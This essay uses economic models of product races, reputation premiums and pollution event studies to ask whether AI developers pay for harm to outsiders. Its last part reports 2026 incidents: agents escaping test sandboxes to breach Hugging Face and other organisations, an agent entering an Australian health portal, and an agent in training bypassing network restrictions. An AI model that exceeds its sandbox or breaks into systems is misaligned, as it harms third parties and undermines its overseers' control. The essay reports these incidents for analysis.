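# Who pays for the defect? Speed–quality models of product races and the case of AI catastrophe

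## What do speed–quality models assume about who pays for a defect?

A speed–quality model is a mathematical account of how a company decides when to launch a new product. More time in development usually makes the product better, but it also keeps the product off the market while rivals sell theirs. Management scholars began to build these models in the 1990s, some fifteen years after economists began to build related models in which companies race to be first to a patent. Both kinds of model now influence how people think about developers of artificial intelligence (AI), a small group of companies that compete to release more capable systems and may skimp on safety under the pressure. Applying product models to AI carries over their assumption that a company loses money if it launches too early, and so has a reason to wait.

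A company choosing a launch date has to avoid launching too early or too late, and *New Product Development* (Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho, 1996) gives an example of each mistake. General Electric launched a refrigerator too early, with a new rotary compressor that failed in use, and had to recall and fix more than a million machines. Apple launched its Lisa and Macintosh computers too late in the early 1980s. The project was so ambitious that the launch slipped by several quarters, earnings dropped sharply and the share price fell to less than half its early-1983 level.

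A defect is a fault in a product that can cause harm after launch. Outsiders, whom economists call third parties, are people harmed by a product that they don't make, sell, buy or use. The internal cost of a defect is the part that falls on the company through lost sales, reputation, recalls, fines or damages. The external cost is the part that falls on outsiders and that the company does not pay. When a refrigerator stops cooling, its maker and owner lose something, but the neighbours lose almost nothing. The owner's loss becomes the maker's loss to the extent that owners complain, sue or switch brands. Outsiders have no purchases to withhold, so the company has only a weak private incentive to prevent their losses, a textbook conclusion that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI.

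### A model of the launch date

Cohen and colleagues describe a company that is developing a replacement for a product it already sells. The replacement has a market for a fixed period, after which it is worth nothing, like a pocket calculator or a software package once the next generation arrives. Development has two stages. In the Design stage, the team generates concepts, designs the product and analyses the engineering. In the Process stage, it works out how to manufacture the product, and builds and tests prototypes. Performance is a single number that rises at a constant speed within each stage, depending on the team's size and productivity, and the gains from the two stages add up.

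With the two stages folded into one and the notation simplified, the company's profit over the window is

profit = m₀ · q₀ / (q₀ + R) · t + m · q / (q + R) · (T − t) − c · t

Here T is the length of the window, t the launch date, q₀ the performance of the old product and R the performance of the rival's. The new product reaches q = q₀ + v · t, where v is the speed of improvement. The company would earn m₀ per month if every customer bought its old product, and m if every customer bought its new one. The development team costs c per month. The fractions are market shares. A new product that performs as well as the rival's wins half the market, and one that performs twice as well wins two thirds.

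If the company delays the launch by a month, it gains a slightly larger market share for all the months that remain. But it pays another month's wages and gives up the extra money the new product would have earned that month compared with the old one. The best launch date is when the gain from waiting equals the loss. Waiting gets less attractive as time passes, because fewer months remain and each further improvement in performance wins fewer customers than the last.

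In Cohen and colleagues' model, a large market and high margins favour a later launch and a better product, contrary to the common advice that faster is better. So does an old product that still sells well, since the company earns from it while it waits. The company should take longest when its rival is moderately strong, because it hardly needs the improvement against a weak rival and can hardly profit from it against a very strong one. A shorter window brings the launch forward, but less than proportionally. In the paper's example, halving the window from 10 to 5 moves the best launch date from 3.7 to 2.1. The paper also shows that a company launches too early if it aims to recover its investment as quickly as possible, a goal close to one that Hewlett-Packard had set for its engineers.

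Their most surprising result is that faster development always leads to a better product but need not bring the launch forward. Suppose the window is 10 months, the old product and the rival's both perform at 1, m₀ and m are both 1, and the team costs 0.1 a month. If performance improves by 0.1 a month, the best launch date is about 2.4 months in, with performance at 1.24. If the team doubles its speed to 0.2, each month of development yields more, so it is worth developing for longer. The best launch date is then about 2.9 months in, with performance at 1.58. The launch comes forward again only at much higher speeds. At 0.8 a month, the best date is about 2.6 months in, with performance at 3.08. This result would be reassuring for AI, where developers are getting faster, if a better product there also meant a safer one.

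In the model of Cohen and colleagues, profit consists of sales of the old product, sales of the new one, and wages, so launching too early hurts the company only by winning fewer customers. The formula has no term for recalls, fines, damages, or harm to people who are not customers, even though the paper uses a General Electric recall to motivate the model. The model also assumes that the company reaches a given level of performance with certainty and that customers can recognise it when they buy, so a hidden fault would not count as low performance. Adding outsiders' losses as a separate quantity that falls with every month of extra work would not change the best launch date, because those losses are not part of the company's profit.

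Taken literally, the model's advice on how to divide development time can discourage the testing that would find hidden faults. Cohen and colleagues prove that a company should give all the time it can spare to whichever stage raises performance faster, and only the technical minimum to the other. Testing belongs to the Process stage, so a company that raises performance faster by adding features than by refining its manufacturing should test as little as it can. That advice is sound only if testing has no purpose beyond raising performance.

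This is reasonable for a paper about packaged software, computer hardware and consumer electronics, where the main risk of a weak product is that people buy another one. The paper proposes extensions to cover pricing, changing demand, team size, advertising and rivals who respond, as the basic model treats the rival's performance as fixed.

Patent-race models do let rivals respond to one another, but they leave out quality. In Loury (1979), *Market structure and innovation*, identical firms each spend a sum at the outset. The more a firm spends, the better its chance of finishing in any given month, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. As the number of firms grows, each spends less, yet the first success comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation under the same title, make spending a running cost that each firm pays until somebody wins, and find that each firm then spends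 more, not less, as rivals are added. Doraszelski (2003) classes both models as "memoryless" because a firm's past effort doesn't affect its present chances. Both also fix the innovation in advance, so a firm can finish sooner by spending more but not by making something worse. Loury does find that firms spend more than is good for society, but the waste is duplicated effort among the competitors. A later model by Hopenhayn and Squintani comes closer to the worry about haste, since firms that fear pre-emption patent too early and cut their research short. Society then loses the further development of the innovation, but no bystander is harmed.

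### Why drug companies do not race to the bottom

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is the best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to AI. It considers several companies working on a similar system, with the largest reward for the first to finish. If one company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. The paper calls this a race to the bottom on safety. Its argument starts from the question of why drug companies do not generally race to the bottom, even though speed is worth a great deal in their industry too.

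They answer that more established industries have internalised a larger share of the cost of safety failures. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

Askell and colleagues offer this as the most plausible explanation but do not test it. In a footnote they allow for other explanations. The best strategy in a technological race may be not to seek a strong lead, or some unidentified factor may make cutting safety unattractive, in which case it might protect AI as well. They also mention that people have voiced the same worry about nanotechnology in food, a new technology inside an old and regulated industry. Their explanation combines four mechanisms, and the drug industry's record does not reveal which of them is responsible. A drug company generally needs a regulator's approval before it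 can sell a new medicine. If that requirement accounts for most of the difference, the drug industry is weak evidence on whether lost sales and lawsuits would be enough to hold back a company that did not need approval.

Askell and colleagues expect all of these incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, so they cannot pay less for a dangerous one. The developer may not know either, because neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, are hard to interpret. An overconfident company may therefore release something harmful in good faith. Regulators have the same trouble judging safety, and companies can leave a country whose rules they dislike. More speculatively, Askell and colleagues add that if progress came in sudden jumps, one company might gain so large a lead that its rewards would no longer depend on what customers thought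 of its product, and liability would come too late to matter.

The reason most relevant to who pays is that AI harms are likely to reach outsiders. This happens with ordinary products too. Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles in 2018 because of a possible brake fault, and Askell and colleagues point out that such a fault endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. With AI, most of the people at risk may be outsiders. Software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending can wrong the defendant, who did not buy it. A faulty system in control of something critical could hurt a large part of society. Some of the damage might fall on future generations, who cannot penalise anyone. The harm may also be too large for the company or its insurer to cover. A company that can lose no more than it is able to pay has reason to give the worst outcomes too little weight.

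Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit in order to examine a bad case, though they do not believe it. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge evidence that latecomers often do better. Where speed is worth little, companies have little incentive to cut safety, whoever pays for a defect.

Some of this is out of date. In 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI. By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, identified 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025, and a few jurisdictions that had begun to turn such practices into law. Most of the measures remained voluntary. The report's judgement about incentives is much the same as the earlier one. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms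 are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential AI harms fall on third parties, as with non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims bear the psychological and social harm. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. It is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with such harms, partly because responsibility is spread over model builders, application developers, deployers and users.

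Other recent work applies the point to harms that are closer to catastrophe. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), when companies release models that make cyberattacks easier, the costs fall mainly on victims and institutions and do not fully enter the decision to release. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a multi-round survey of 272 experts, includes the most extreme version of the argument, which is that a developer could earn trillions from a system able to automate the whole economy, but if the same system led to human extinction, nobody would be left to hold the developer liable. This is reasoning rather than measurement, and it leaves out that the developer's owners and staff would die too. A disaster might also hit every AI company at once, which *Both eyes open* (2023) models alongside the harm to outsiders.

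A catastrophe, meaning harm far larger than the responsible company could pay for and possibly with no recovery, could differ from the refrigerator in four respects, while ordinary products usually differ in only one. First, the cost may be external. A car with bad brakes may injure a pedestrian, but a court can make the manufacturer pay, and the manufacturer has the money. Second, the cost may be uninsurable, so that neither the company's assets nor any policy would cover it and a court's order would recover only a fraction. Third, the defect may be undetectable before launch, in which case another month of testing does not improve the product as another month of development does in the model of Cohen and colleagues. General Electric released its compressor without having found the fault, but still bore the cost because its engineers could reach the machines in customers' kitchens. Fourth,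 the damage may be irreparable, so that a recall could not undo it.

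## When do markets make a company pay for the harm it does?

In the model of Cohen and colleagues, customers can see how good a product is and buy less of a weak one. Hidden faults are harder to punish, because customers discover them only after buying. In the early 1980s economists worked out how the hope of future sales can still keep a company from cheating, even when it could get away with it once. Financial economists have since used share prices to measure what companies lose when their misconduct or accidents reach the news. Both lines of work suggest that a company loses much more when it harms the people it trades with than when it harms anybody else.

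### The premium that a cheat gives up

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market in which no court or anyone else enforces contracts and managers place no value on honesty. Before paying, buyers can check only that a product meets some minimum quality. But once a company has sold one buyer something worse than it promised, every buyer knows, and nobody will again buy anything from it that they can't check in advance.

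Even widespread gossip doesn't keep companies honest on its own. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, a company makes no profit on good products, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. It does better to sell one round of bad products at the price of good ones. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check, so the better product disappears from the market.

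When the price is above cost, the company earns something on every sale, and it loses all its future earnings if it cheats. It stays honest as long as those future earnings are worth more today than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium over cost to "protection money" that consumers pay to get what the company promised.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also finds that good products must sell at a premium. The simplest formula for its size comes from an earlier version, Shapiro's working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980):

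p = c + r · (c − c₀)

Here p is the price of a good product, c the cost of making it, c₀ the cost of making the worst product the company can sell, and r the interest rate over one period, the time it takes to make and sell one round of products. An honest company earns p − c in this period and every later one, which is worth (1 + r)/r · (p − c) today. A company that cheats earns p − c₀ once and then leaves the market. The formula gives the price at which these two profits are equal. At a lower price every company would cheat, and a higher price would attract new companies until it fell.

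Suppose a good appliance costs $100 to make, a shoddy one that looks the same in the shop costs $60, and the interest rate is 10 percent per period. The premium is 10 percent of the $40 difference, or $4, so the good appliance sells for $104. A company that cheats by selling the shoddy one at that price makes $44 once. An honest company makes $4 now and $4 in every later period, which is also worth $44 today. If the price were $102, cheating would be worth more than honesty ($42 against $22), while at $110 honesty would be worth more ($110 against $50).

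The $4 repays a company for earlier losses or spending. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has no reputation, so it must sell its first good appliance for $60, the price of a shoddy one. It loses $40 on that sale, which is exactly what the later premiums are worth to it. In Klein and Leffler's model, companies compete the profit away by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo, advertising or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like collateral, since a company that cheats loses it.

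The premium in the example is small because buyers find out after a single period. Shapiro calculates that it would have to rise from $4 to about $24 if buyers took five periods to discover that an appliance was shoddy, and to $40 if they noticed a shoddy appliance only one time in ten. He gives a product's safety features as an example of a quality that is hard to detect even after purchase. Guarantees don't fully solve the problem. A washing machine expected to last ten years may have only a one-year guarantee, so its maker can still save money by skimping on the other nine.

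A legal minimum standard makes it easier for reputation to keep companies honest. If the law forbids the $60 appliance and the worst one a company can sell costs $80 to make, a company that cheats saves only $20, and the premium falls to $2. Regulation and market discipline therefore support each other, which makes it even harder to tell which of them keeps drug companies careful.

Klein and Leffler state the conditions the mechanism needs. Buyers have to know who made the product. Otherwise a bad product hurts the whole industry's sales, and the company that made it bears only a small part of the loss. A company that cheats must not be able to start again in the same industry under a new name. There must also be no foreseeable last sale. In a known final period a company has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat at any price. Buyers know this and pay only for minimum quality, so the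 company has no future sales to protect in the period before either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, until nobody makes good products. Trust can survive if companies eventually close but nobody can say when. The company with a runaway lead that Askell and colleagues worry about is close to the final-period case, because its future income no longer depends on what customers think of it.

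Both models also assume that the person who receives the bad product paid for it. Suppose instead that the company saves its $40 by dumping waste it used to treat into a river. The appliance is as good as before, so even if every buyer learns about the river the next day, the company keeps its sales and premiums unless some buyers care enough about the river to change brands. It also saves $40 on every appliance. If its competitors do the same, the price will fall and the buyers will gain from the pollution. Raising the premium wouldn't protect the people downstream, because buyers who are satisfied with the appliance have no reason to stop paying it.

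### Measuring a lost reputation

To find out how much companies lose in practice, researchers use event studies, which measure how share prices respond to news. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, first estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, using 200 trading days that end about six weeks before the news. From that they forecast the return for the day of the first press report and the day before it. The difference between the actual return and the forecast is the abnormal return, which is the investors' estimate of what the news will cost the company. The researchers then subtract the legal bill, which includes fines, damages, clean-up and the cost of complying with the rules, and count the rest of the loss as reputational.

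Suppose a company is worth $1 billion. Because the market has risen, its shares are forecast to gain 0.5 percent, but they fall by 2.5 percent. The abnormal return is −3 percent, or $30 million. If fines and repairs come to $10 million, the company has lost $20 million in reputation, but if they come to the full $30 million, it has lost none.

The method reflects everything investors expect to happen, including departing customers, higher staff costs and stricter terms from suppliers. But the remainder also includes costs the researchers failed to count, such as lawyers' fees and lost profits from a practice that the company has to give up. This makes reputational losses look larger than they are, so a result close to zero is more convincing than a large one. The method also covers only companies with traded shares, and only misconduct that somebody discovered and reported.

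The table sets the results of such studies for four kinds of event next to the people who suffer most in each case.

| Event | Who mainly suffers | What happens to the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| Financial misreporting | Investors | About two thirds of the loss is reputational |
| Product recalls | Buyers | Reputational losses are substantial |
| Poor air safety | Passengers | Reputational losses are often large |
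| Environmental violations | Mostly outsiders | The loss is about as large as the legal penalties |

The entries for recalls and air safety come from Karpoff and colleagues' brief summary of two studies, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) and Mitchell and Maloney (1989). The summary doesn't include the size of either loss.

The evidence on fraud is the most detailed. False accounts inflate a company's share price, so part of the later fall only corrects this. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, subtract this correction and the legal penalty from the loss, and 66.6 percent remains. This remainder is the reputational loss, which represents the business the company can expect to lose as investors, customers and suppliers change the terms on which they deal with it. It is more than seven and a half times the legal penalty. An earlier study of frauds against private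 parties, by Karpoff and Lott (1993), put the reputational share above 90 percent.

Two of the examples that Karpoff and colleagues give in 1999 show the losses that Klein and Leffler's model predicts. Sears lost money after systematic fraud was discovered at some of its car-repair centres, as did Beech-Nut after its apple juice for infants turned out to be sugar water coloured with caramel. In both cases customers had paid for something they could not check, learned that they had been cheated, and could go elsewhere.

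### What polluters lose

Pollution is a better test of what happens when a company harms outsiders, since the people who drink the water or breathe the air have often bought nothing from the company. Karpoff and colleagues give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but customers have no direct reason to buy less as long as the plating is good.

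*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) is the standard study. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, its sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them. The study compares abnormal returns over the two days around the first press report with the legal penalties. Companies that break environmental laws lose a statistically significant part of their market value, but the loss is about as large as the legal penalty. Companies with larger penalties also lose more value, as one would expect if investors were only estimating the legal penalty.

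The 1999 paper, an earlier study with a smaller sample, gives the comparison in more detail. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine collected 283 cases from the *Wall Street Journal*'s index for 1980 to 1991. They include a chemical company that gave regulators false data about its discharges into a West Virginia river and a burst storage tank that spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. When the first report contained an allegation, the company's shares fell an average of 1.58 percent more than forecast. When the first report announced charges or a lawsuit, they fell 1.92 percent more. Reports of a settlement had no measurable effect, probably because investors already knew about the case.

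For 35 of the allegations and charges, the paper also reports the legal penalty the company eventually faced. The average penalty was 1.70 percent of the value of the company's shares and the average abnormal fall was 1.55 percent, so the penalty accounts for the whole fall, with no further loss to attribute to reputation. The same is true of a larger set of 72 cases, which includes penalties that were still only possible at the time of the news, with penalties of 2.85 percent and a fall of 2.05 percent.

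With only thirty-five cases and such widely varying penalties, a modest reputational loss could go undetected. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 analysis on violations from the same two decades and confirmed that share values fell but that there was no significant reputational penalty. They then ran the same test on more recent violations and found smaller falls in share value and, again, an insignificant average reputational penalty. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so the check is not fully independent, but the later violations were new data that could have produced a different result.

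### Is it the victim that matters?

Fraud, recalls and pollution differ in more than their victims, so a rival explanation is that dishonesty is what damages a company's reputation, whoever suffers from it. False accounts show everyone who deals with a company that its managers lie, whereas a leaking tank may show only that they were careless. But companies also lose reputation through recalls, which can follow from honest mistakes, so harm to the buyer seems to damage a company's reputation even when nobody has lied.

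Another possibility is that the pollution cases were less serious. The median fine or damage award in the 1999 sample was only $600,000, although a few very large cases pulled the average up to $9.43 million. Karpoff and colleagues accept that the harm to society may have been small on average, in which case a small reputational penalty would be no surprise. Event studies can't settle this, because they measure what the company loses and not what its victims lose. So they also can't give the internal share of a pollution case. They show that the internal cost was roughly the legal bill, but not how much of the damage that bill covered.

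A company's concern for its reputation can still protect outsiders when the fault that hurts them also hurts its customers. A car maker that fits good brakes to keep its customers also protects pedestrians, and an airline that keeps its passengers safe also protects the people under the flight path. This protection disappears when a product harms outsiders but works well for the customer. For example, an AI model that helps a user break into someone else's computer harms the computer's owner but gives the user what they wanted.

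### Boycotts, employees and very large disasters

Karpoff and colleagues' results suggest that market reactions to pollution are small on average, though they don't rule such reactions out. If investors expected a boycott, a polluter's shares would fall by more than its legal bill. Karpoff and colleagues also discuss the arguments of people who believe that polluters do pay in the market. Customers might boycott a polluter, and local communities might resist its next plant. Customers might also take a falsified discharge record as a sign that the company's products are unsafe, so that harm to outsiders would become a concern for buyers too.

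Investors might fail to foresee a boycott, and a two-day window would then miss its effect. For 64 of the 283 cases, Karpoff and colleagues found a later article with more information about the violation. Shares fell by only 0.37 percent around those articles, which is not distinguishable from zero. If investors had badly underestimated the consequences at first, the second fall would probably have been larger. This is a weak test, because a boycott can take years to build and need not coincide with a newspaper article, but it does not support the idea that the main loss comes later.

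Companies act as though a violation could hurt them. *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility* (Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues) studies what companies do in the years around a major violation, such as an oil spill or a large labour verdict. After the news comes out, companies do more to build their reputation, and the stock market responds well to these efforts. But the efforts typically don't benefit the people the violation harmed. Companies aim them at consumers whatever the violation was, and after environmental violations also at employees and shareholders.

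This is the best evidence that staff and investors care about pollution, since companies would have little reason to court them otherwise. It also fits the theory, because consumers, employees and shareholders can take their money or labour elsewhere, which the people living beside a spill cannot do. But the gestures do not seem to go with better conduct. Cai and colleagues find that companies that took more environmental actions afterwards had smaller reductions in later environmental penalties.

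The average case may also be a poor guide to a disaster. In December 1984 poison gas leaked from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of nearby residents. Karpoff and colleagues record a settlement of $350 million, but treat Bhopal as one of five extreme cases and leave it out of their main comparisons. Their sample includes the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, but it ends before a jury awarded $5.3 billion in 1994, and the paper counts only the smaller sums reported by 1991. The finding that reputation hardly matters therefore applies to ordinary violations. Customers, employees and investors may react much more strongly to a widely known disaster, but a handful of such cases is too few for an average to show it.

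Large falls do happen. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* selects, from 1,221 pollution lawsuits between 2003 and 2020, the 55 in which one of the five largest companies in an industry had an abnormal fall of 5 percent or more. Because these lawsuits were chosen for the size of the fall, they are weak evidence of how common such falls are. The reputational loss is only what remains of a fall after subtracting the expected damages and clean-up costs, which can be very large. In the 1999 sample, the biggest fall was 31 percent in two days, at Rollins Environmental Services, after Louisiana officials announced that they would close one of its waste facilities. A waste company that loses a facility loses the income from it, whatever its reputation.

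A lawsuit against one company might also change how others behave. The spillover paper tests whether 146 competitors of the sued companies cut their chemical releases afterwards. If they do, outsiders gain something that an event study of the sued company misses. But the paper argues that competitors want to avoid lawsuits of their own and to reassure the people they deal with, so any cuts would still be partly due to the law.

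Some newer studies do link pollution and other irresponsible conduct to a worse reputation. Chortareas, Kou and Ventouri, in *Corporate pollution and reputational exposure*, study 745 American companies between 2007 and 2019 and find that higher chemical emissions go with worse ratings of reputational exposure. Nardella, Brammer and Surdu (2020), in *Shame on who?*, find that irresponsible conduct can lower the scores that evaluators give a company, depending on its earlier standing and on what the courts decide. These results don't contradict the event studies, because a company can be rated poorly without losing money. A master's thesis by Charfi does use share prices and finds significant falls after environmental violations are announced, but the falls are larger when the penalties are high, as one would expect if legal costs were driving them.

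Wehrly, who worked on both the 2005 study and its replication, writes in the project report *Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs* that many researchers believe polluters hurt their reputations, but the literature has yet to produce convincing evidence. That is a fair summary for ordinary violations, but the question is open for disasters on the scale of Bhopal.

If companies face almost no reputational penalty for harming outsiders, legal penalties have to provide nearly all of the deterrence. Karpoff and colleagues drew this conclusion in 1999 from Gary Becker's theory of punishment, in which the expected penalty for an offence, legal and reputational together, should equal the harm it does to society. On that theory, legal penalties should be higher for pollution than for fraud, because customers and investors already punish fraud.

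The penalties in their sample were substantial but hard to predict. Company size, type of pollution, type of legal action and the party that brought the case together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in fines and damages. Brady and colleagues find that the average penalty was higher in the more recent period but smaller relative to the companies' value.

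## Have AI developers paid for harm to outsiders so far?

In the event studies, polluters lost about as much as their legal penalties. If AI developers resemble polluters, an incident that hurts outsiders should cost them little beyond legal penalties and whatever they choose to give up. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check. None came close to a catastrophe, so they show how customers, investors and courts treat a developer after fairly small harms, but are only weak evidence of what would follow a much larger one.

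### Three break-ins

In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that should have kept them off the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They reached five datasets belonging to Hugging Face's customers, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report that draws on NBC News. The attack also affected part of OpenAI's research infrastructure but not, according to OpenAI, its customer data or commercial services. The models were still experimental, so nobody had bought them.

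Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue OpenAI. He asked the company for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done, TechSpot reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI took in slightly more than $100 million on an average day that quarter.

Public authorities were less forgiving. In early August fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its material on the Hugging Face attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth first. OpenAI replied that California was singling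 it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI does business, according to Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If he wins, the main harm to OpenAI may be slower development.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and that they happened during misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. The three organisations were accidental targets, whether or not they were also Anthropic customers. Anthropic later cited its recent cybersecurity incidents in the prospectus for its share sale, as an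 example of what can go wrong when AI acts with a lot of freedom, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) notes that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, but the suit concerns the claim that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, not these breaches.

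The Australian case is the smallest, and the one in which the developer paid least. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting public-health data entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and opened private files. OpenAI's own review found that the agent had not reached any patient records, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* in the Czech trade magazine Computertrends. OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the government in September by emailing a low-level public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, first said that an inquiry would consider criminal charges. By November he was calling the hack minor, and the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, adds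 that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI will probably face no consequences. Australia plans to regulate developers, but that will not make OpenAI pay for this incident.

OpenAI's internal cost in Australia was therefore close to zero, apart from some embarrassment and staff time. The external cost was also small, as far as anyone knows, so the case can't show whether a developer would bear so little of the cost after doing serious damage.

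### Chatbot deaths and pirated books

In the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, the person who died was usually a user. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his misuse of the product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists this and many later suits. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the parents of a 31-year-old woman sued OpenAI over advice that allegedly led her to stop taking her epilepsy medication, and that eight states have filed their own suits over harm to users.

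Users are not outsiders, even when they pay nothing. They and their parents can leave for another chatbot, so Klein and Leffler's mechanism can apply to them. OpenAI responded to the first suit, and Bonta said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" by the steps it had taken (*California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). But by then OpenAI faced a lawsuit, an attentive regulator and worried parents, and it is impossible to tell which of them prompted its response.

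Other suits concern outsiders in the full sense, people whom a user harmed. In Connecticut a man killed his mother and then himself, and the plaintiffs say ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The widow of a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT enabled the attack. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report what a school shooter had typed into the chatbot. These claims are unproven, and some may be weak. One plaintiff says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. If the allegations hold up, though, the victims were not customers who could respond by cancelling a subscription, and they can make OpenAI pay only through a court.

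The largest sum on record also went to outsiders. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion plus interest for downloading millions of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). The harm came from how Anthropic built its product, not from a fault in it, so calling it a defect is a stretch. But it is the clearest example so far of outsiders making an AI developer pay. The authors already had a legal claim, they could show which books Anthropic had copied, and Anthropic had the money.

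The bill came to about a third of the $4.6 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned in 2025, but less than 5 percent of the $33.2 billion it earned in the first nine months of 2026. Observer reports the 2026 figure from the company's share-sale filing in *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). A fixed penalty shrinks relative to revenue as a company grows, so it is a weaker deterrent for any company that expects to be much richer by the time it has to pay.

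### What the pauses cost

AI developers may have lost more through their own decisions to pause or delay work than through court orders. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool-using work on its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

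OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its flagship model that it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within the limits testers had set, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

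Neither company has put a price on these decisions, but one cost in the launch-date model of Cohen and colleagues is easy to estimate, which is the extra sales a new product would have brought in during the delay. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was about $10 billion, or $770 million a week. If the new model would have raised that by an illustrative 10 percent, each week of delay would cost $77 million and a three-month delay would cost $1 billion. A delay would still cost far less than losing the business, because the old models would keep selling.

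The estimate leaves out the revenue lost when customers move to a rival during the delay and stay there, which could easily be the larger cost. Anthropic released new versions of its two leading models on 9 November, so OpenAI's customers had an alternative.

### Did customers or investors react?

The attack on Hugging Face happened early in what became OpenAI's best quarter so far. The table compares OpenAI's finances with Anthropic's. An asterisk marks figures that the press attributed to unnamed sources or reported without a source. The OpenAI figures are mainly from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Many of the Anthropic figures are from its own filing, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO*.

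| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion* | Nearly $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50 percent* | About 47 percent |
| Annualised revenue | About $50 billion at the end of September* | $65 billion at the end of July*, $81 billion at the end of October |
| Valuation before the break-ins became public | $852 billion (March) | $965 billion (May) |
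| Valuation in November | $1.25 trillion (private funding round)* | About $1.5 trillion (at the price of its share sale) |

The two companies calculate revenue differently, so their growth rates are more informative than the amounts. Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue also differ. One put it at $70 billion in September, but *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expects to reach that level only by the end of the year.

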